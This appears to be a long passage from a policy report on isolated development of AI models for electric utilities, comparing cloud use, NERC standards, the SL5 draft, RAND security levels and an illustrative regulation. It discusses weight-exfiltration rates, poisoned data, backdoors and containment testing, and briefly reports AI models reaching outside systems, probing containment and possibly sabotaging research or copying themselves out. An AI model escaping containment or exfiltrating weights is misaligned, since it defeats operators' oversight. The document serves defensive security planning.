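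Folkerth adds that vendors are moving their products to the cloud regardless of the standards. For example, Folkerth says the on-premises versions of endpoint detection, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour, are becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. This affects isolated networks most, because a detection tool that depends on a cloud service doesn't work there. A company that chooses an air gap today may therefore see its monitoring get worse every year, even if it changes nothing.

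The argument is especially strong for small utilities. A large cloud provider employs specialists who watch for attacks day and night, while a small utility may have two or three people who also look after the office computers. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) summarises a NERC industry survey in which respondents ranked a compromised cloud environment eighth among security risks and a shortage of cybersecurity staff ninth. The survey had only 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, the results suggest that companies see understaffing as about as dangerous as the cloud itself.

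However, a provider's skill mainly protects the parts of the system it manages. The provider can replace failing hardware and patch its own software promptly, but the customer still decides who may read a file. Microsoft's researchers set that access incorrectly on the company's own cloud. If many utilities use one provider, a single failure or intrusion could affect them all. The case for cloud security tools is therefore stronger than the case for moving every system to the cloud, and it gives little reason to put a training network there if the company can run one competently itself.

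### Proof, responsibility and data location

Suppose an auditor asks who can physically reach a power company's control server. If the server is in the company's own building, the company can show its badge records and the date it cancelled each former employee's access. If a cloud provider hosts the system, many of the provider's employees may be able to enter the buildings, and the provider is unlikely to give each customer a list of them. Energy Central's *When you move your BCS to the cloud* identifies what evidence a provider can supply as one of the most important questions the drafting team had to settle before writing requirements.

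An independent certificate is the obvious substitute, and the team must consider it under the project's charter. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, already provides one for federal agencies. A certificate can show that a provider screens its staff and secures its buildings, but not that the utility set its own permissions correctly. The auditor would need to accept the certificate for the provider's controls and examine the utility's controls directly.

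Morgan Lewis points out that proof of compliance may then depend on contracts. If a provider has secure systems but no duty to keep logs, report incidents or help with an audit, its customer could be unable to demonstrate compliance. The notes in NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) show that the team was still asking what notice a provider would give of an incident and how to keep the process traceable. Large utilities may be able to negotiate such terms, but small ones, which have the most to gain from a provider's expertise, often have to accept the standard contract.

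Flexible objectives also create uncertainty. Two auditors may disagree about whether a security plan achieves its objective, but they would probably agree on whether a door has a lock. Companies that use both series will have two sets of paperwork.

Data location is a further problem because the grid crosses national borders. A Canadian utility's records could be stored on servers in the United States, or administrators in a third country might have access to them. NERC wants the cloud-specific standard to address these risks.

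The US Department of Energy published voluntary guidance on cloud services for operational technology on 1 December 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) praises the guidance's 56 lists of controls for cloud providers, which a utility could use when negotiating a contract. Under the guidance, a company may reasonably decide to change nothing. But the guidance is not meant for regulatory use, so it doesn't settle what a CIP auditor will accept.

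### What this means for mandatory isolation

NERC's present standards keep covered control systems on hardware the company controls, but they allow remote connections. Companies already use multi-factor login for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems, which would be unnecessary if those systems were air-gapped. The standards are therefore not a halfway step toward requiring isolated AI development.

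The 15-minute test is a more basic problem because it excludes nearly every training network. A tampered model might cause harm within seconds of taking control of a generator, but months could pass between the tampering and the installation. To cover that period, a rule would have to apply to the computers used to produce a model, based on where the model will later run. A rule limited to high- and medium-impact systems would also leave out most of the grid's operational technology.

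A compulsory air gap would prescribe a method just as NERC is moving towards standards that set objectives. Supporters of the 100-series could reasonably object that it repeats the mistake they are trying to correct. Anyone drafting the requirement would have to resolve this conflict, and the best way is to keep the requirement narrow. If it covered only the training of models that will control important equipment, companies could still use cloud security tools everywhere else, and the generator company could go on training its maintenance predictor wherever it liked.

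## The SL5 draft standard for air-gapped AI development

Security Level 5 (SL5), a voluntary draft standard for AI laboratories, mainly covers training networks, nearly all of which NERC's standards leave out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes that laboratories develop, train and internally use their most capable models on a network with no outside connections. Some of its controls would also suit a power company, while others only work for very large models.

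### Who wrote it and what attacker it assumes

The draft came out in March 2026 as version 0.1. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote it. They worked with about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, data centre companies and government. The acknowledgements list security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

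This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The aim is to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories' current best practice falls short of SL5.

The five security levels come from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts about how to stop thieves from copying the weights of leading AI models. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system can probably keep out.

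| Level | Attacker | How RAND would protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and encryption, usually in an ordinary cloud |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Access only through restricted software, with capped output, or on an isolated network |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | A physically separate system with a hardware limit on output |
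| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

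Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. A state would waste nearly all of that money if it spent it on stealing one utility's failure predictor. States also target utilities, and RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure. But for a utility's training network, the more realistic attackers are criminals, insiders and ordinary state operations, which correspond to SL3 or SL4. RAND lists an isolated network as an option at SL3, so a utility could use one without adopting the rest of SL5.

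The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems that many other organisations also use. Many of these controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires an organisation to control the flow of information between systems according to a policy it defines. The draft fills in this blank with a rule that all outside data must wait in a staging area until it passes screening. A utility that already uses the catalogue could copy this entry without adopting the rest of the draft.

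### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The outer layer of the design is an air-gapped network where staff develop, train and use models. It can include several sites joined by encrypted links, so the air gap surrounds the whole group rather than one building. Each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether "long-distance network connections can be adequately secured" against the strongest states.

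This network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that reads them directly. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, although each one is connected to the wider network by a link with a strict speed limit. An enclave has to stay in one building and can't have a direct network link to another enclave. Anything too large to send over the speed-limited link travels on encrypted disks, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

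Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and the AI processors check the signatures themselves. Engineers can't write and run new code there interactively. In the wider network, they can run code that has not had a full review, but only in a confined environment with few privileges.

Two network layers would probably be excessive for a power company with three people building a failure predictor, but the company could still separate experiments from approved code. Staff would experiment freely on the isolated network, then use only signed code for the final training run, which produces the model that goes to the plant. The company would then know exactly which code produced that model. A signature only shows that somebody approved the code, though, so staff could still have signed one of the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning.

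A utility can't meet the draft's hardware requirements. They call for AI processors that can hide data from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell processors don't fully qualify, because their memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor and their security design does not cover physical attacks. A utility that buys eight processors can't persuade a chipmaker to change a future design, though a large laboratory may be able to.

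### How long a stolen model takes to leave

The speed limit on data leaving an enclave is a defence against theft. The laboratory enforces it in hardware, so an intruder who defeats every other control still can't send data out any faster. The draft does not set a rate and lists "specific bandwidth thresholds for exfiltration prevention" among its open questions.

If the limit were 1 megabit per second, a 1-terabyte file of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 93 days to copy out, giving defenders that long to notice the traffic. A 50-megabyte failure-prediction model (400 million bits) would take less than seven minutes.

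RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. For SL4, RAND gives the example of letting out no more data per year than 5% of the weights' size. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. The table compares the two rates. The sensor readings assume 27 generators with 20 sensors each, and one four-byte reading per sensor per minute.

| File | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 50 gigabytes a year |
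|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 20 years |
| 700-billion-weight model at four bits per weight | 350 gigabytes | 32 days | 7 years |
| 31-billion-weight model at four bits per weight | 16 gigabytes | 36 hours | 4 months |
| Ten years of sensor readings | 11 gigabytes | 25 hours | 12 weeks |
| Failure predictor | 50 megabytes | Under 7 minutes | 9 hours |
| Network diagram | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 21 minutes |

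This control therefore works for large models but does little to protect an operator's small models or network diagrams. It would slow down a thief who wanted all the sensor readings, but the thief could take the more useful diagrams in seconds. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say that a laboratory needs other controls if they are not. RAND likewise warns that limits on transfer speed may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

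A tighter limit on outgoing data would not solve the utility's problem, because any limit that stopped a thief from sending the model out would also stop the utility from sending out a release. A laboratory can keep its weights in the enclave permanently, since its users need only the model's answers, but the utility's model runs elsewhere and has to leave the training network at every release. The utility would do better to have no outgoing connection and to carry each release out on a disk that a second person has checked.

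Stealing a large model could also take less than 93 days, because a thief may not need the whole file. A compressed copy often works well, and even part of a model may be useful. RAND therefore advises laboratories to set limits as if the weights were no more than a tenth of their actual size, which reduces 93 days to about nine. At SL5, RAND would cap the total data leaving the isolated network at 50 gigabytes a month. A thief who needed only 100 gigabytes could in theory take it in two months, but several people would have to approve each removal, and each disk could hold no more than a hundredth of the model.

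Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

### Screening for poisoned data

The draft requires the staging area to be physically separate from the internal systems. Software there must screen everything a model might read, including code, images and configuration files, for poisoned training data and instructions meant to hijack a model. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where a person can review it and decide whether to release it.

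Nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably. Thiergart and colleagues describe the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and list as an open question whether "robust detection of adversarial content is achievable". They are also unsure how to test and certify the detection software. They require the staging area anyway and have laboratories fund research into better detection.

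The draft is also inconsistent about human review. Under its overview, data stays in the staging area until both software and a person have checked it. The detailed controls require human review only for data that the software flagged or could not process, and sometimes only for a sample of that data. Malicious data that the software missed would then enter unread, and the experiments with 250 documents suggest that a small amount can be enough to poison a model.

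A utility could copy one of the draft's precautions at little cost. The laboratory records which version of the detection software screened each batch of data, so it can screen old data again when the software improves. A power company could keep this record in a spreadsheet, along with a list of the models it trained on each batch. If a better test for falsified failure records came out later, staff would know which batches to check again and which models might need retraining.

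### Vetting and two-person rules

An air gap doesn't stop an employee who is allowed inside it. The draft therefore sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and for the top two levels the employer also interviews applicants and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, with the shortest interval for the most sensitive jobs.

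Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them at the highest level.

A private employer can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues question whether "private-sector vetting is sufficient for SL5" and suggest that laboratories may need government help. They also note that laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

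RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A utility with three model developers easily meets the few-dozen limit, but in such a small team, the person who requests a transfer may also be the only one available to approve it.

Two-person approval of transfers is probably the most useful of these rules for a utility. If the training network receives 40 deliveries a year and a second employee spends an hour on each, the rule adds 40 hours of work a year. The second person could also catch honest mistakes, such as the wrong folder on an outgoing disk. Keeping two people in the room at all times would take much more staff time, because a developer who worked there full time would need a full-time companion.

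### Checking that the network is really isolated

The draft requires laboratories to test whether data can get out, but lets them decide how often. RAND describes a way to automate the test at SL4. A program inside the protected system keeps trying to reach a computer on the internet, and if it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed.

Recent incidents show why such tests are necessary. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected environments that were meant to be simulated to the internet. In November OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. It also reported that its strongest models now continually test the containment. After an earlier OpenAI incident, *Frontier AI Testing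 Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported experts' view that tests of the most capable models may need air-gapped environments.

A similar configuration mistake could leave a utility's training network connected to the internet for months, even though a failure predictor won't initiate a connection itself. The automated test needs only a small program inside the network and a server outside that raises an alarm if a message arrives. It can't detect a forbidden USB drive or a laptop with its own mobile connection. To find unauthorised equipment, RAND recommends frequent physical inspections at SL5, for example every week, in which staff look for hidden devices and replaced cables.

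### What laboratories and utilities need to protect

An AI laboratory's main concern is theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train leading models as an unprecedented concentration of value, including weights, algorithms and training data. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND gives the reported cost of training GPT-4, now an old model, as $78 million.

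RAND's 2024 report covers only theft of the weights, not poisoning or other attacks on integrity. The SL5 draft adds integrity and availability, and protects research, inputs and outputs as well as the weights. It treats AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as a type of insider, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at them.

The power company's predictor is worth little to anyone who doesn't own similar generators. Plant data and a correctly working model matter more to the company, so it should put more effort into staging, signed code and two-person transfers than into protecting the weights from theft. The draft also requires shielded rooms and equipment racks that block radio signals, which would be very hard to justify for a network that holds vibration readings.

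Network diagrams are more like a laboratory's research know-how than its model weights, because they are small and copies end up in many places. RAND considers know-how far harder to contain than weights and has since defined five separate security levels for it.

Laboratories and utilities also differ in how much downtime they can accept. At SL5, RAND puts the security of the weights ahead of uptime, so staff may not connect an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. A utility could follow that rule on its training network, but on a control network the rule could prolong an outage.

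Work on related standards for AI data centres has continued since March. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a NIST draft, SP 800-239, which analyses threats to these centres and recommends basic protections. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard may be more useful to utilities, because SL3 addresses threats from criminals and insiders and would cost far less to reach than SL5.

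## How a requirement for isolated development could be written

China's rules for power control systems, NERC's grid standards, the US nuclear cybersecurity rule and the nine agencies' guidance don't require operators to develop AI models in-house or on an isolated network. The SL5 draft calls for air-gapped development, but it is voluntary and applies to AI laboratories. Rules in other countries or sectors may go further.

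The US Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems (DoD, 2025) mentions air-gapping a training environment as one option. The guide doesn't bind utilities, and the only reason it gives for air-gapping is to avoid harming high-performance computers. In the T&D World article *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, Murali Bisa, who designs AI systems for utilities, argues that the industry has no agreed security principles for AI in operational technology. He proposes five, including one-way data flow out of the control network and offline software collections. These mostly concern where a model runs and don't specify where the operator trains it.

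### Existing standards that could hold the rule

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under it, the owner divides a system into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and identifies the conduits (communication paths) between them. The owner then assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level, from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources. These levels are unrelated to RAND's five security levels.

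The power company could make its training network one zone, the staging area another and the plant's controls a third. It would then have conduits for plant data coming in, checked files coming in and finished models going out. The company could describe a route as a conduit and set rules for it even if the route is a disk carried by hand rather than a network connection.

The owner decides which equipment belongs to the system under assessment and could easily leave out a training network that controls nothing, so a rule would have to include such networks explicitly. IEC 62443 has separate parts for owners, service providers and product suppliers, so it can cover a vendor that trains models. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a group of control-system suppliers convened by the International Society of Automation, points out that regulations usually bind operators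 and not their suppliers. Most US infrastructure sectors have no regulator of this kind.

A regulator could also fill in the blanks in NIST's SP 800-53 control catalogue to cover AI training.

| Control | What it governs | How a rule could fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Which data may move between systems | Only checked files from the staging area may enter the training network |
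| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Stopping data from leaving, and testing whether it can | Test every hour |
| SC-32, partitioning | Separating parts of a system physically or logically | Separate training computers physically |
| SR-4, provenance | Records of where components and data came from | Include base models, training data and labels |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | Changes that need two people's approval | Include releases of new weights |

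An overlay is a set of controls adapted to one purpose. NIST already has one for supply chains, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to write several for AI. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's January outline (2026) uses predictive maintenance as one of two examples for the first overlay. The example model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and creates work orders, much like the power company's. The outline covers both on-premises and cloud models, so NIST evidently doesn't intend to rule out the cloud. It lists SC-7(10) but proposes only to add explanation to that control, which would leave each company to decide how often to test. It also assumes that a security failure would do moderate harm,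 which underestimates the harm when a model controls a large generator.

NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps, including controls missing from the catalogue, so someone could propose adding isolated training. It planned to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026, but in early December the January outline was still the newest text on the project's page. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. It says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so the overlay would be binding only if a regulator or a contract required it.

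### The EU AI Act

Unlike the IEC and NIST documents, the EU AI Act is law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

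The European Commission interprets the infrastructure category narrowly in its draft guidelines. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and a government has designated its user a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a small utility.

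Systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private utility could install a model in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years. It is unclear whether retraining it every year would count as a significant change.

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning but does not specify how. Harmonised standards will supply the detail, and regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the parts of the Act they cover. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

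The planned cybersecurity standard is the obvious place for a rule on isolated training, which it could list as one accepted method for infrastructure. A compulsory air gap wouldn't suit the standard, because it will presumably cover every kind of high-risk AI, including software that screens job applicants. Operators can already require isolated training in their purchasing documents, without waiting for the standard.

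### Choosing models by the consequence of failure

The suppliers' briefing sorts AI by how much harm the controlled system could do. At the highest level, which includes nuclear safety systems and NERC's high-impact systems, machine learning is allowed to act alone if engineers can test it thoroughly, but generative AI may advise an operator and not act alone.

That distinction makes sense for deciding how much freedom to give a model, but it is a poor guide to how securely a company should train it. A predictive model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still contain a backdoor that testing misses.

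A scope clause should treat human approval of a model's output as grounds for exemption only if staff have both the time and the information to catch a mistake. In one of the briefing's invented examples, an operator uses a day-ahead forecast to set the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station. The forecast is wrong, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. The operator had time to check the limit but lacked the live grid data that would have exposed the error.

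The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. This distinction is hard to draw because a vendor could describe the same product either way.

The Commission does not treat a model that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline as high-risk, because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. NERC, by contrast, ignores backups when it decides which systems its rules cover. The Commission's approach seems better for AI training because it gives companies a reason to keep independent alarms, but those alarms must not depend on the controller that feeds the model.

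### An illustrative requirement

The following text is only an illustration. No standards body has proposed it, and a regulator would need to refine it with operators and lawyers.

1. Scope. These clauses apply to an AI model if a wrong output could injure people, interrupt an essential service or destroy major equipment, and staff would lack the time or information to prevent the harm. This test does not cover a model if a protective device that works without the model, its inputs and its computers would prevent the harm. The clauses also apply to any model whose training data includes network diagrams, control logic or protection settings.
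2. Data and training.
   - Version A: The operator shall store the training data, and train and test the model, on computers with no connection to any other network. Files shall enter and leave only on physical media.
   - Version B: The operator shall store the training data, and train and test the model, so that no single mistake, stolen credential or compromised device lets an unauthorised person read or change the data, the training code or the weights over a network.
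   - Both versions: An operator that hires others to do this work shall hold them to the same clause.
3. Incoming files. Staff shall hold every outside file in a staging area, record its source and hash, scan it, and test software and models on a machine that holds no useful credentials. A second person shall approve the transfer. This clause covers software, base models, data, labels and any documents that the model will search.
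4. Release. The operator shall protect a finished model as strictly as the most sensitive data used to train it. Before release, staff shall test the model on records that the operator has verified, two people shall approve it, and staff shall record its hash. Staff shall install only a file that matches that hash.
5. Testing. Under Version A, a program on the training network shall try to reach an outside computer every hour, and an alarm shall sound if it succeeds. Under Version B, an independent tester shall switch off one safeguard at a time, at least once a year, on a copy of the system that holds dummy data, and try to reach that data. Under both versions, staff shall search for unauthorised equipment every three months.
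6. Exceptions. A senior manager outside the AI project may approve an exception in writing for up to 12 months. The record shall give the reason, the remaining risk, the temporary protections and the end date. Only the regulator may approve a renewal.

Each clause has a different purpose, and an auditor would ask for different evidence.

| Clause | Purpose | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
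| 1. Scope | Limit the expense to models that could contribute to serious harm | A list of all AI models, the worst likely result of an error in each, and tests of any independent protective device |
| 2. Data and training | Stop one error from exposing or corrupting everything | Network drawings, an equipment list, and contracts with outside developers |
| 3. Incoming files | Keep out known threats and make bad files traceable | The record of source, hash, scan and approval for files the auditor picks |
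| 4. Release | Prevent leaks and swapped models | The hash of the model now running, compared with the release record |
| 5. Testing | Find isolation that has failed unnoticed | Alarm logs, including a deliberate test alarm, and inspection notes |
| 6. Exceptions | Allow urgent work without permanent gaps | Signed exceptions, with proof that staff ended each one on time |

For the third clause, the auditor should pick files from the training computers and look for their entries in the log, because picking entries from the log would never reveal a file that somebody forgot to record. If 20% of the files have no entry, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only 5% have no entry, the chance falls to 40%, and the auditor would need to sample 59 files for a 95% chance.

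The third clause includes searchable documents because an attacker may not need to alter the model to cause harm. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose vendor-supplied assistant searches engineering manuals and incident tickets. An attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine to an operator under time pressure.

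Bisa would ban any model "trained on unknown data sources" from processing grid data. Read literally, that would exclude nearly every open-weight language model, because developers seldom publish their full training data. The illustrative clause would require the operator to record the base model's source and test it, which is weaker but achievable.

The hourly test in the fifth clause costs almost nothing once it is running. If somebody plugs in the wrong cable, the company finds out within an hour. An annual test would leave such a mistake unnoticed for six months on average.

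The sixth clause is based on the US military's procedure for deviations. According to DoD, a system's owner records each deviation in the security plan, and a senior official decides whether to accept the risk. The owner tracks any remaining risk in a separate plan until somebody resolves it. The illustrative clause adds an end date and requires renewals to go to the regulator, because a manager could otherwise renew the same exception every year.

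### Comparing the air gap with the outcome

Version B is based on Microsoft's leak, which a single badly made link caused. Suppose a company protects its data with two safeguards, each wrongly configured 5% of the time. One safeguard alone would leave the data exposed for about 18 days a year, while two that fail independently would leave it exposed for about 22 hours. The second safeguard adds little if one administrator sets up both and makes the same mistake twice.

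| | Version A: air gap | Version B: outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An auditor can look for cables and wireless devices | Auditors may disagree about what counts as a single mistake |
| Cost | Separate equipment and a lot of carrying by hand | Often less equipment, but more expert design and testing |
| Loopholes | A company can comply with the clause and still train on poisoned data | Safeguards that seem separate may share an administrator or a password |
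| Ageing | Easy to check for decades, but may block better methods | Allows new methods, but auditors have to keep up with them |

Cloud storage could satisfy Version B. If an account requires a valid login and rejects every connection from outside the operator's own network, one carelessly shared link won't expose the data. The cloud provider's administrators are harder to address, because the operator could declare them "authorised" in its contract and technically comply while hundreds of people it doesn't know had access. To prevent this, Version B would need to define an authorised person as somebody the operator has approved by name.

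Version A also has a loophole. A company could do nearly all the training on a connected server, then move the model to a disconnected room for a short final round. The clause forbids this, but an auditor who inspects only the room wouldn't notice. Checking the training logs would expose it, because they record how many hours the isolated computers ran and what the training there started from.

The best solution is probably to make Version B the rule and name Version A as one way to satisfy it. A company with a tested air gap would pass without having to argue about single mistakes, while a company with a different design would have to prove that it works. Europe's harmonised standards work similarly, and the arrangement also fits the objective-based approach of NERC's draft 100-series. A regulator could revise the list of accepted methods every few years without rewriting the rule.

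### Testing the two versions on four cases

The requirement does not cover the power company's failure predictor if the predictor learns only from sensor readings and the generators have vibration alarms with their own sensors. It does cover the predictor if the alarms take their readings from the same controller as the model, because a missed failure could then destroy a generator.

Version A bans the one-way link that carries readings from the plant's historian to the training network, so staff would have to go back to carrying a drive between the two every month. Version B permits the link. Version A should allow one-way links into the training network, even though the result would no longer be a strict air gap.

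Next, suppose a turbine manufacturer uses data from 30 utilities to train a model that shuts turbines down automatically. The model is clearly in scope. Under Version A the manufacturer would need an isolated network and would have to collect the data on disks, which it might refuse to do for one customer. Under Version B it could stay connected if it proved that its safeguards worked.

In either case the utility can't easily see what happens at the manufacturer. Thapa and colleagues observe that existing frameworks give operators little guidance on models that a vendor controls. Thirty separate audits of one manufacturer would be wasteful, so an independent certificate makes more sense. The utility would still have to check the file on arrival and test the model before installing it.

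The third case is an open-weight language model that the power company fine-tunes on its work orders. The model is in scope if those orders include network diagrams. Its original developer trained it on connected computers that the power company never controlled, so a literal reading of either version would ban every such model. The rule needs another sentence stating that the second clause begins to apply when somebody starts adapting a general-purpose model to the infrastructure task. The base model then counts as an incoming file.

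That sentence leaves a gap because a backdoor in the base model would pass through both versions, and the release test might not find it either. The company can reduce the danger by limiting the model to sorting and summarising notes, with no ability to change work orders.

The last case is a small water utility that has no AI staff and buys a model to control its pumps. The model is in scope unless a mechanical relief valve and an independent low-pressure alarm would prevent serious harm. Under the EU's draft guidelines, the AI Act might not apply to the utility if no government has designated it a critical entity, even though its customers would lose their water if the model failed.

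Version A is easier for this utility. Its manager can ask the vendor whether the training network is disconnected and put the answer in the contract. Under Version B, the manager would have to judge a technical argument about independent safeguards, and nobody on the staff could do that without help. A flexible rule can therefore be harder for small operators, though an independent certificate would again help.

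The other clauses are also hard for a utility with one IT employee, who can't be both the first and the second approver. A plant operator with a short checklist could be the second approver for releases. Several utilities could share a staging area, although they would all be at risk if it were compromised. If even these arrangements are too much, the utility should probably keep a conventional pump controller.

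### Whether to require in-house development

A rule could go further and require the operator's own staff to build the model. This would keep sensitive records away from outside contractors and give the operator people who understand the model when it goes wrong, but it would not guarantee isolation. A utility's engineers could train a model in a rented cloud account and expose it with one careless link. The data is better protected when a contractor trains the model inside the operator's closed network, as Naver did for KHNP, the Korean nuclear operator.

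An in-house requirement would also exclude operators that can't hire AI developers. The water utility would have to give up the pump model, even if a competent vendor could train it more safely than a newly hired employee. A manufacturer that sees failures at 30 utilities has far more examples to learn from than any one of them. Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use becomes the system's legal provider and takes on most of the duties a vendor would otherwise have.

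The requirement should specify the operator's control over the model and leave the choice of developer open. An additional clause could read: "The operator shall be able to run an approved version of the model without the supplier's network, refuse updates, obtain the training records, and forbid the supplier to use the operator's data for any other purpose." An auditor could check that the model runs independently by disconnecting it from the supplier for a week, and could check the other three provisions by reading the contract.

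The operator's own staff should still verify the test records and approve the release, because these tasks depend more on knowledge of the plant than of AI. The water utility's staff could feed the pump model last year's pressure readings and compare its commands with what they did at the time. They would notice if it commanded a pump to run against a closed valve.
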